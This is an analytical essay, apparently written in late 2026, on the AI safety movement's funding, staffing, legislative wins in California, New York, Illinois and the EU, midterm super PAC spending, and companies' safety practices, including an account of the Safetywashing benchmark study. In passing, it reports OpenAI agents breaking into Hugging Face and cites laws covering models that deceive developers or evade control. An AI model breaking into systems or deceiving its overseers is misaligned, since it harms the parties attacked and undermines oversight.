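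*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) puts the four companies' planned capital spending at $725 billion, 77 per cent above the $410 billion of the year before. Most of it is for data centres and their chips. Safety donors gave about 14 cents for every $100 the four companies invested in 2025, and may give about 26 cents for every $100 in 2026.

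This share is tiny but rising. To keep pace with the four companies, donors would have to give about $1 billion in 2026, and Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit that much. This conclusion would be wrong only if nearly half of the expected money did not arrive. By a stricter measure, cash spent each year, the share might be flat, because so many of the new grants run for several years.

The comparison also leaves out what companies spend on their own safety teams. If that spending rose as fast as their investment in data centres, including it would raise the share in both years without changing the trend. Nobody outside the companies can check whether it rose that fast.

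### A few donors

Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 per cent of Manifund's 2025 total and 54 per cent of its 2026 total. Without the OpenAI Foundation's unconfirmed grants, the 2026 share would be 62 per cent. By this measure, the field depends less on a single funder than it did in 2025.

The field has fewer independent funders than the names of its funds suggest. Of the $63.1 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, Tallinn is paying $34.1 million and Moskovitz, who joined him that year, $29 million. The fund recommended $34.3 million in 2025, when Tallinn was the only funder, so almost all of its growth comes from Moskovitz, who already finances Coefficient Giving. Both men also contribute to Lightcone Commons, a new platform for joint grantmaking. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving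 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as separate supporters of one research group. If that support had come a year later, Moskovitz's money might have been behind both.

Because so few donors give most of the money, donation totals are weaker evidence of how many people are interested. Coefficient Giving's commitments have risen sixfold since 2024, but this may mean only that two rich people and their advisers became more worried. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* called it striking that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had all been in the field for a long time, and that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from new donors. There are some exceptions. In September 2026 Jan Beckers, a German technology investor, committed €50 million over three to seven years, though he was not entirely new to the field, having co-founded his foundation in 2023.

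A dominant funder can move fast. Coefficient Giving approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. But if such a funder changes its mind, or loses its fortune as FTX did, many groups suffer at once. Groups that hope for a grant may also avoid proposals that the funder dislikes.

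The next wave of money could create a different dependence, on the value of AI companies. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, funders are considering how to spend billions of dollars that employees of AI companies may give away. Many of those employees own shares, so a slowdown in AI could shrink the donations that pay for campaigns to slow AI down. Some funders have tried to avoid this dependence. Astralis, which works in Europe and Asia, refuses money from major AI companies and their staff. Coefficient Giving gives any shares it acquires in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its funding of AI policy does not depend on the shares' value.

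### Counting the people

The most detailed public headcount estimates how many full-time staff each listed organisation devotes to AI safety. Its compiler looked at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess.

| | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | 300 | 600 |
| Policy, governance, advocacy and other work | 100 | 500 |
| Total | 400 | 1,100 |

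Technical staff doubled, while staff in policy and similar work grew fivefold, from a quarter of the field to almost half. This fits a shift in strategy toward changing rules and institutions much better than it fits a loss of interest.

The estimate has several weaknesses. The 2025 edition covered more organisations than the first, so some of the apparent growth comes from better counting. Readers found one group listed twice and thought the figure for Google DeepMind was too low. Nobody knows how many company employees work on safety part of the time. The charts of earlier years are even less reliable, because the compiler assumed that each organisation had its current staff from the day it opened. They therefore show Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers from its founding in 2010.

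Some of these errors overstate the growth and others understate it, but none is big enough to turn it into a decline. Google Scholar profiles provide separate evidence of growth. In 2022 the compiler found 45 researchers there who listed AI governance as an interest, and by 2025 there were more than 300. Some were probably doing the same work before under another label, but they would not have switched to this one if it were unfashionable.

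No equally detailed count covers 2026. If the field still had 1,100 people, the donations expected this year would come to about $1.7 million per person, even though companies pay the salaries of many of them. The field has presumably grown, but spending per researcher is also rising. Coefficient Giving encourages its grantees to ask for more computing power and for salaries that can compete for talent, so funding can rise sixfold without a sixfold increase in people.

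The number of people working on AI safety has probably not kept pace with the industry as well as safety funding has. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, five times as many as the whole technical safety field, though many of them sell or support products. The number of machine-learning papers published each year has roughly doubled every two years, which means it grows 2.8-fold in three years. Technical safety staff only doubled between 2022 and 2025. If their output per person stayed the same, safety's share of the papers fell by almost 30 per cent.

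That is a rough inference about papers from data on people. Classifying the papers themselves would be better, but as with the estimates for universities, the result would depend on what counts as AI safety. Including or excluding work on making image classifiers robust, for example, can change the count more than several years of growth.

### How the field recruits

Far more people apply for AI safety funding than get it. Manifund reports that one round in 2026 received 581 applications and funded 33, though reviewers had endorsed 91.

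The number of applications roughly measures interest in joining the field, but it is easy to inflate, because a training fellowship that leads to a well-paid job at an AI company will attract people who mainly want the job. The number of training places is a better measure of how fast the field can grow, and the supply of mentors limits it. Hiring managers complain that experienced researchers are scarce and that each can supervise only a few beginners. This explains how Coefficient Giving can report more promising projects than people to work on them while many beginners struggle to find a place. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes a bet that a lot of money is about to arrive and that the field has too few organisations to use it.

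Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how people come to join in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They call AI safety an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of deciding what is true. They examined four activities that hold it together:

- web forums and career advice
- forecasts of AI progress
- safety research
- prize competitions

The AI safety movement's typical recruit is a computer science student in the United States who worries about the ethics of AI. The student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and finds online forums where people debate how to do the most good. People there persuade the student to make a career of reducing AI risks. The student then joins a technology company to build large language models and spends evenings reading safety papers from the forums.

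The example is hypothetical, though Ahmed and colleagues say it approximates a real path. The recruit ends up inside a company without leaving the community. In their view, the spread of members through industry, universities and policy organisations ensures that the community continues to influence public debate about AI. They noted that the community was "still going strong" after the FTX money had gone.

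The study also gives a reason for caution about growth, because if the same forums, advisers and funders shape most recruits, a thousand recruits may provide fewer than a thousand independent judgements. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, makes the related criticism that the field escaped the baggage of academia by building its own intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. Tsimerman's institute is one attempt to recruit from outside that world. The main career channel, however, has become more specialised. 80,000 Hours, an advisory organisation that grew out of effective altruism, has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016 and more recently decided to focus on it.

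### When researchers join companies

Independent groups regularly lose staff to AI companies, which pay more and have the most advanced models. The movement loses someone who stops working on safety to build products, even if they still worry about AI, but not someone who continues the same research with better equipment. The move is absorption if the company gives its safety staff the power to delay or change a product, and closer to co-optation if it publishes their papers but ignores their advice.

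The headcount doesn't distinguish these cases because it includes company safety teams. If a researcher leaves a charity for Google DeepMind's safety team, the total stays the same, or rises if the charity hires a replacement.

Coefficient Giving is trying to draw people the other way, out of leading AI companies, because it believes many of their employees could achieve more by starting their own projects. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund these founders, and the largest organisations could receive $200 million or more. If many employees accept, the companies will have served partly as a training ground. Other moves are harder to classify. In July 2026 Michael Belinsky left Schmidt Sciences, a foundation with no stake in OpenAI, where he ran the AI safety programme. He joined the OpenAI Foundation, which may soon have far more money to give away.

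Anecdotes like these can't settle the matter, but a researcher could by taking the independent groups' staff lists from 2022, adding everyone who has since completed a fellowship, and recording each person's employer and duties every year. For those at companies, the researcher would also need to know whether they or their managers had ever delayed a release. If most of the people who left were writing product code by 2026, the movement would have a serious problem that is easy to miss while its budgets grow. If most were doing safety work with real authority, the companies would have adopted much of the movement's agenda.

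Even then, each departure to an AI company would leave one fewer person who could investigate that company as an outsider. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, helped carry out an independent investigation. If OpenAI had hired him beforehand, the headcount would have stayed the same, but somebody else would have had to do the investigating.

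## Which demands became law

Policy, governance and advocacy staff were the fastest-growing part of the AI safety field between 2022 and 2025, so their work should have influenced legislation. By December 2026, legislators had turned parts of the pause letter's list of demands into binding law, mostly as requirements to publish plans and report accidents. None of the laws described here requires a pause or makes a developer prove a system is safe before training it.

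The table covers six of the letter's seven demands. (The seventh, for institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption, is too broad to look up in a statute.)

| Demand | Binding in December 2026 | Who must comply | Maximum penalty | Missing or still to come |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capable regulator | The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | New York's new office starts work under a law in force from January 2027; the US federal testing centre cannot compel anyone |
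| Oversight of powerful systems | EU: assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents. California: publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents | EU: generally, makers of models that took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train. California: above 10²⁶, with most duties only for companies with over $500 million in revenue | EU: as above. California: $1 million per violation | New York and Illinois follow in January 2027; none of these laws tracks large pools of computing power |
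| Watermarking | EU and China: label or mark AI-generated content | Companies that offer generative AI there | EU: as above. China: penalties under existing internet laws | No duty to make leaked models traceable |
| Auditing and certification | No compulsory outside audit of the most advanced models | – | – | Illinois requires annual audits from January 2028 |
| Liability | EU: makers of defective software, including AI, must compensate people it harms. California: defendants cannot plead that the AI acted on its own | EU: makers of products sold from 9 December 2026. California: anyone who develops, modifies or uses AI | Damages, which courts set | No US federal law |
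| Public funding for safety research | No legal duty to spend | – | – | Governments fund some research by choice |

The American AI testing centre, originally called the US AI Safety Institute, has changed its name a second time. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) gives the new name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and predicts that lawmakers will ask how changes of staff and leadership have affected the centre's independence. New York has gone further. Its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers, will have broad authority to write and enforce rules for AI developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

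Legislators have done the least about the demand for public funding. A California law provides for a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for AI research and safety testing, but only if the legislature funds it.

### Independent audits

The demand for audits is the easiest to follow, because legislators wrote it into successive bills and removed it from several. In April 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked governments to require outside auditing and certification of specific AI systems.

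SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, came closest to that. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. From 2026 their developers would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. They would also have needed a way to shut a model down, and could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. They would have judged that risk themselves, although Tyler Cowen had described the bill as requiring approval in advance. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security.

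Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on their report. The official analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), calls it much narrower than its predecessor and "very light-touch". An earlier version required independent audits from 2030. To meet opponents' concerns, the legislature removed the audits and made other cuts:

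- The top penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- The revenue above which a company counts as a large developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
- Contractors lost the protection that the bill gives to whistleblowers.
- Companies no longer have to publish their risk assessments of models that they use only internally, and instead send the state a confidential summary.

SB 53 still requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. But it sets no standard for that use, so a company that hardly uses any can apparently comply by saying so. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he criticised it for covering too few models. Yet SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, has the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test, so its lighter duties probably explain his change of mind better than that objection does.

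The law's definition of a "critical safety incident", which developers must report within 15 days, is also narrow. An AI agent's break-in at another company, like the one at Hugging Face in July 2026, would qualify only if it injured somebody, caused harm on the scale of a catastrophe (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or $1 billion in damage), or involved a model deceiving its developer in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

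New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became milder after the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, complaining that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, brought it close to California's law. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that they lowered the penalties and replaced a test based on the cost of computing with the $500 million revenue test. The amendments also removed a ban on developers releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

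New York's law is stricter than California's in some ways. It requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026) and disclose their owners (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). But it does not require an audit.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as modelled largely on the Californian and New York laws, with annual independent audits added. The law takes effect in January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the audits apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and only the state's attorney general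 can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Latham & Watkins calls this a compliance audit, which is weaker than what the pause letter called for, audits against strict protocols shared by all developers. A compliance auditor can find that a company has broken its own safety rules, but may have no grounds to object if those rules are weak.

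Newsom signed two more California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. Earlier versions of SB 813 would have created a state commission to set standards for assessing AI. The standards would have had two levels, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, one for compliance with the law and a more demanding one for safety. The final text drops the commission and the standards. It gives an existing agency until January 2028 to decide how to recognise "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit. A court may consider an audit in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, but the audit does not settle the case.

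AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From January 2029, only people on a state register may audit compliance with Californian law. Successive digests in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that an earlier version set the date at 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. It also bans conflicts of interest in general, but an auditor who hopes to work for an AI company the following year still has a reason to audit it leniently.

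The first compulsory audits will begin in Illinois, where companies will have to hire auditors from a profession that barely exists. California will not have a register of auditors until a year later, and it will supervise them without requiring anyone to hire them.

### Revocation, delay and the White House Accord

The federal government also had binding rules for a while. In October 2023 President Joe Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government when they were training one and to share the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The movement's gains in the states are more durable than that order was, because they are statutes, and repealing a statute takes a vote of the legislature.

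Opponents of state rules have therefore tried to get Congress to override them, which lawyers call preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which set up an AI Litigation Task Force in the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. But the order could not repeal any law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act that month. In March 2026 the White House was still urging Congress to preempt state laws, according to Cooley. Congress had not done so by December.

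In Europe, the delay came through a new law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the law, in force since 27 July, postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The delay sets back AI ethicists more than the safety movement, because a separate part of the Act covers the most capable general-purpose models.

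That part became stronger in the same summer, when the European Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. Companies have had duties under it since August 2025, though models already on sale before then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to reduce a serious risk. As a last resort, it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the European market. Of the measures described here, these powers come closest to the halt on development that Bengio and colleagues wanted governments to be able to order.

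The Commission's powers fall short of that request, since withdrawing a model from the European market does not stop a company from training the next one elsewhere. By December 2026 the powers had been in force for only four months, so there was little evidence of how they work in practice. A regulator may also hesitate to withdraw a model that thousands of European businesses depend on.

The main result in Washington in 2026 was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Two months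 earlier, Illinois had made much the same commitments compulsory and attached a penalty.

This kind of accord is closer to co-optation than absorption, because the government adopted the movement's language of audits and controls but required nothing. The companies could still keep their promises, and because the promises are public, journalists and staff can point to them if the companies fall short. But if Congress later decides that the accord makes a statute unnecessary, the accord will have hurt the movement.

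### The money spent on elections

Both sides of the argument over state AI laws used super PACs in the 2026 elections. These are American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future started in August 2025, backed mainly by OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. It aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who proposed them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Public First started some months later to counter it and push for stricter regulation. Its donors included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who gave $1 million.

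Most results in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), a syndicated report from the days after the vote.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | Light federal rules | Stricter rules |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 (two races still open) | 10 of 17 |
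| Spent on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The win rates, about 85 per cent against 59 per cent, overstate the industry committee's success because Leading the Future gave widely to candidates in safe seats, many of whom had no record on AI. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed federal filings shortly before the vote and found that only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In the general election, Leading the Future spent the most, more than $4.1 million, on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

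The most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York in June. Bores, a member of the state assembly who had written the RAISE Act, lost to Micah Lasher. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks in that race, out of $50.7 million that they spent on all the primaries. (The amounts in the table add up to $23 million, perhaps because committees' own figures include spending that the filings do not.) The result was a clear victory for Leading the Future, but after protests from OpenAI's staff, Brockman dropped a plan to give the committee another $25 million.

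Two other legislators behind state AI laws, Wiener and Colorado's Manny Rutinel, won seats in the House of Representatives with help from Public First. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on the Republican candidate for governor, Byron Donalds, who won and then came out in favour of state AI regulation.

Totals for these committees depend on what is counted. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*, a newsletter from HR NEWS (2026), notes that Leading the Future claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, while its main committee reported $50.3 million to the election authorities. The larger figure covers a network that includes a nonprofit that does not have to name its donors. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller group that favours stricter rules, spent over $1 million against two candidates for Congress, both of whom lost (UA.News,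 *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*).

It is hard to attribute all of Public First's money to the safety movement. Anthropic also gave millions of dollars to an associated nonprofit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections, and a large developer may welcome rules that smaller rivals would struggle to follow. But neither Public First's network nor its opponents' existed before August 2025. People who worry about catastrophe have changed their methods and now pay for election campaigns, and their opponents evidently thought stopping the laws was worth more than $50 million.

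### Congress and the states after November

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Democratic majorities of at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, starting in January 2027. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more state governments.

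Preemption is much less likely as a result. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) explains that Democratic proposals generally treat federal rules as a minimum that states may exceed. Representative Lori Trahan, for example, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill she wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte. Her new version would override only weaker state laws. It would also require disclosure and audits when companies use AI to help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of November.

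Two other proposals match demands in the pause letter. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is likely to chair the Senate's commerce committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before a model's release. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable when their systems cause harm through acts that would be illegal for a person.

Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republicans to pass any of these. If the president vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of both houses to override him, which means about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everybody votes. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes these obstacles as a reason for Congress to settle for lighter rules. Supporters of regulation could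 instead attach their proposals to a bill that has to pass, such as the annual defence budget.

Without Trump's signature, the new majorities can still summon executives, demand documents and refuse money to federal agencies, as Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) points out. House Democrats have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. In November, Republicans and Democrats founded an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, which has more than two dozen members. Its founders want it to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

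Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. The question combined two subjects, so someone angry about an electricity bill could answer yes without having thought about losing control of AI. The poll therefore doesn't show that the election was a vote for the safety movement's programme. Lawmakers who respond to those voters may well begin with data centres.

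### Why counting bills misleads

The number of AI bills is weak evidence that regulation is advancing or has become excessive, because the bills cover such a wide range of subjects. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) counts more than a dozen AI laws in California in 2025, only some of which placed duties on developers of the most advanced models. *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, by the privacy group EPIC, covers the same session and includes laws on browser settings and on algorithms that set prices.

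Laws on the same subject also differ in how much they require, which a count of them doesn't show. SB 813 and AB 1405 are both laws on AI audits, but neither requires a developer to undergo one. SB 1047 would have required audits, but Newsom vetoed it. The EU's Omnibus is a new AI law that mainly postponed an older one. The laws of California, New York and Illinois largely repeat one another, so a company that complies with the strictest will already meet most of the requirements of the others. They may still matter outside those states, since lawmakers quoted by Dougherty (2026), a reporter for Capitol News Illinois, estimate that the three make up about 40 per cent of the American AI market.

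Summaries of the laws can mislead almost as much as totals. Six days after Newsom signed SB 813, GovBuddy's page on it still opened by describing a state commission that legislators had removed from the bill, several paragraphs above the final text. In a local news report, Ramos repeated the governor's office's description of the two September laws as the nation's first standards for independent audits of AI. A reader could easily conclude that California now requires such audits, but the office of Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, called the bill's framework voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

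### Is the agenda becoming law, or only its disclosure duties?

Supporters of the more hopeful reading can point to SB 53's sponsors and content. Two advocacy groups, Encode Justice and the Secure AI Project, sponsored the bill together with an economic policy group. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, which few legislators had discussed before 2023. The law also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and comply with them, which makes promises that companies could once drop quietly legally binding.

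However, the company still writes the promise itself, and may change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer, and far less for the leading ones. In its statement of intent, California's legislature says it wants more transparency but acknowledges that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025).

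The history of the drafts supports the less hopeful reading. California's governor vetoed a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models, and New York's governor had a similar ban removed. An audit requirement was dropped from SB 53, and SB 813 never included a duty to hire an auditor. In each case, disclosure survived but the provision that could have delayed a product did not, so the safety movement got AI safety into American law without most of the power it wanted.

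Illinois and the EU are the exceptions. The Illinois audits give outsiders a legal right to inspect a company, although they start only in 2028 and may test little more than compliance. In Europe a regulator can take a model off the market, and for a company with $500 million in revenue, a fine of 3 per cent would be at least 15 times California's maximum. Judged by the signs of absorption set out earlier, the EU qualifies on paper, but the American states qualify only in part.

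The same demands kept returning after each defeat, often with the same sponsors, which is hard to explain by waning interest. Wiener's SB 1047 failed, but his SB 53 became law, and he is now going to Congress. Disclosure could also lead to stronger rules, because incident reports give legislatures evidence for them. But companies may equally argue that the reports are enough. Whether a regulator ever uses the new information to stop or delay a model will be better evidence of the movement's influence than further bills.

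## How AI companies took up the safety agenda

California's law requires large AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks but lets them decide what the frameworks say. Its effect therefore depends partly on what companies are willing to promise. Some of them began making such promises in 2023, before any law required them to.

### From a worry to a reason to stop

Companies take up a concern in stages. People outside the companies point out a danger, and researchers turn it into a problem they can study. A company then hires a team to work on it, tests new models for it before release, and publishes a policy on what it will do if the results are bad. At the last stage, a bad result can stop a project. A company that never reaches that stage can still truthfully say that it works on the danger, so it is easy to overestimate how fully companies have taken up a concern.

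The fear that AI could help novices make biological weapons has gone through nearly all of these stages. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes the policy as the first of its kind. Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities, and not to release one that was too risky until it had sufficient safeguards. In May 2025 testers found that a new model, Claude Opus 4, might be able to help novices build such weapons. Anthropic released it with stricter protections than any of its earlier models had, which is how the policy was meant to work.

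It is hard to test whether AI could take over AI research and so speed up its own improvement, and a safety policy can't stop a project if nobody can tell when its conditions have been met. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but its models had become too capable for most of the tests of independent work. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff to show that the model could not easily replace an entry-level researcher. In its original review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

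The table shows how far companies had taken up each main practice by December 2026. In the last column, absorption again means companies keep to a practice even when it becomes costly.

| Practice | How far it has gone | Cost to the company | Nearer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | All the leading developers do it | Low, because customers want it | Absorption |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Usual before major releases, but models are outgrowing them | Moderate | Absorption |
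| System cards (published reports on a model's testing) | Usual, but sometimes late or missing | Low, apart from bad publicity | Absorption |
| Safety frameworks | Most companies that promised one in Seoul published it | High, if the company has to stop | Co-optation, as far as the promise to stop is concerned |
| Outside evaluators | Four companies took part in a joint assessment, and Anthropic has let evaluators work inside the company | Moderate, mainly in lost secrecy | Mixed, because they publish criticism but companies control the evidence |
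| Pauses and shelved releases | OpenAI did both in 2026 | High | Absorption, though the company sets the terms |

### Alignment training and the safetywashing test

Alignment training adjusts a model so that it behaves as its developers and users want. In the best-known method, people compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind those people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them worried about the safety of future AI, published an influential version in 2017. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT. A chatbot that ignores instructions is hard to sell, so the spread of alignment training is weak evidence about whether companies would accept safety work that hurts their business.

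It is also unclear how much of this work makes AI safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) tests whether better scores on safety benchmarks reflect anything beyond more capable models. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety.

The researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each test to a mean of zero and a variance of one, so that tests with more widely spread scores did not count for more. Then they used principal component analysis to find the first principal component, the weighted combination of tests along which the models differed most. The capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ, where B is the table of rescaled scores, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and PC₁ is the list of weights. This score accounted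 for about 71 per cent of the variation in the chat models' results.

Finally, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability score and by their score on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. At 100 per cent, the more capable model is always the safer one. Zero means there is no relation, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on safety. They treated correlations below 40 per cent as low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another.

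| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, for experiments in supervising very capable AI | 77.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally in decisions | 33.2% |
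| GCG | Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

"Safetywashing", a 2024 paper, found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks it examined correlated strongly with models' general capabilities. A company could improve its results on those benchmarks by training a bigger model, then advertise the improvement as progress on safety.

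The choice of formula alone can produce this effect. The Brier score is a common measure of calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Suppose one model gives every answer 90 per cent confidence and gets 90 per cent right, while another gives every answer 60 per cent confidence and gets 60 per cent right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and the second 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Lower is better, so the more accurate model appears better calibrated. Among the language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent when Ren and colleagues measured only the gap between confidence and accuracy.

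One objection is that a high correlation may mean a property does improve with capability. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is safer in that respect, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues largely accept this, and conclude that safety researchers should work on problems that bigger models alone will not solve. Researchers can therefore use the test to help identify where extra work is needed, but not to decide whether a property matters, and a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good.

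It is also unfair to treat some benchmarks as measures of safety. GPQA is bound to test capability, because researchers who study how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do need questions that most people can't answer. Ren and colleagues reply that companies misuse benchmarks regardless of what the designers intended. Google DeepMind, for example, reported results from a part of a bias test that the designers had included only for comparison.

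The sample is another weakness, because companies with more computing power may also do more safety training. That would produce a correlation even if capability did not itself make models safer. The results also come from models available by mid-2024, and correlations can change as models improve. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that some older tests of resistance to trick questions may have measured something distinct when they were new. The strongly negative result for WMDP is close to what a capability test would give with its scoring reversed. WMDP avoids the charge of safetywashing only because a company can't improve its score by making its model more capable.

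Ren and several of the same colleagues followed their own recommendation in 2025 with MASK, a benchmark that separates honesty from accuracy. It compares a model's statements under pressure with its answers to neutral questions, so a mistaken model can still count as honest. They found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Measures of sycophancy and honesty are therefore better than TruthfulQA for detecting safety progress that companies would not have made anyway.

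The test is also relevant to the headcount of safety staff. Ren and colleagues argue that people often accept research as safety work because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it, and that companies facing public pressure have a motive to encourage this. Some people on a growing company safety team could therefore be doing work that mainly makes the models more useful, and it would be impossible to tell how many from the headcount alone.

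### How companies kept the Seoul promises

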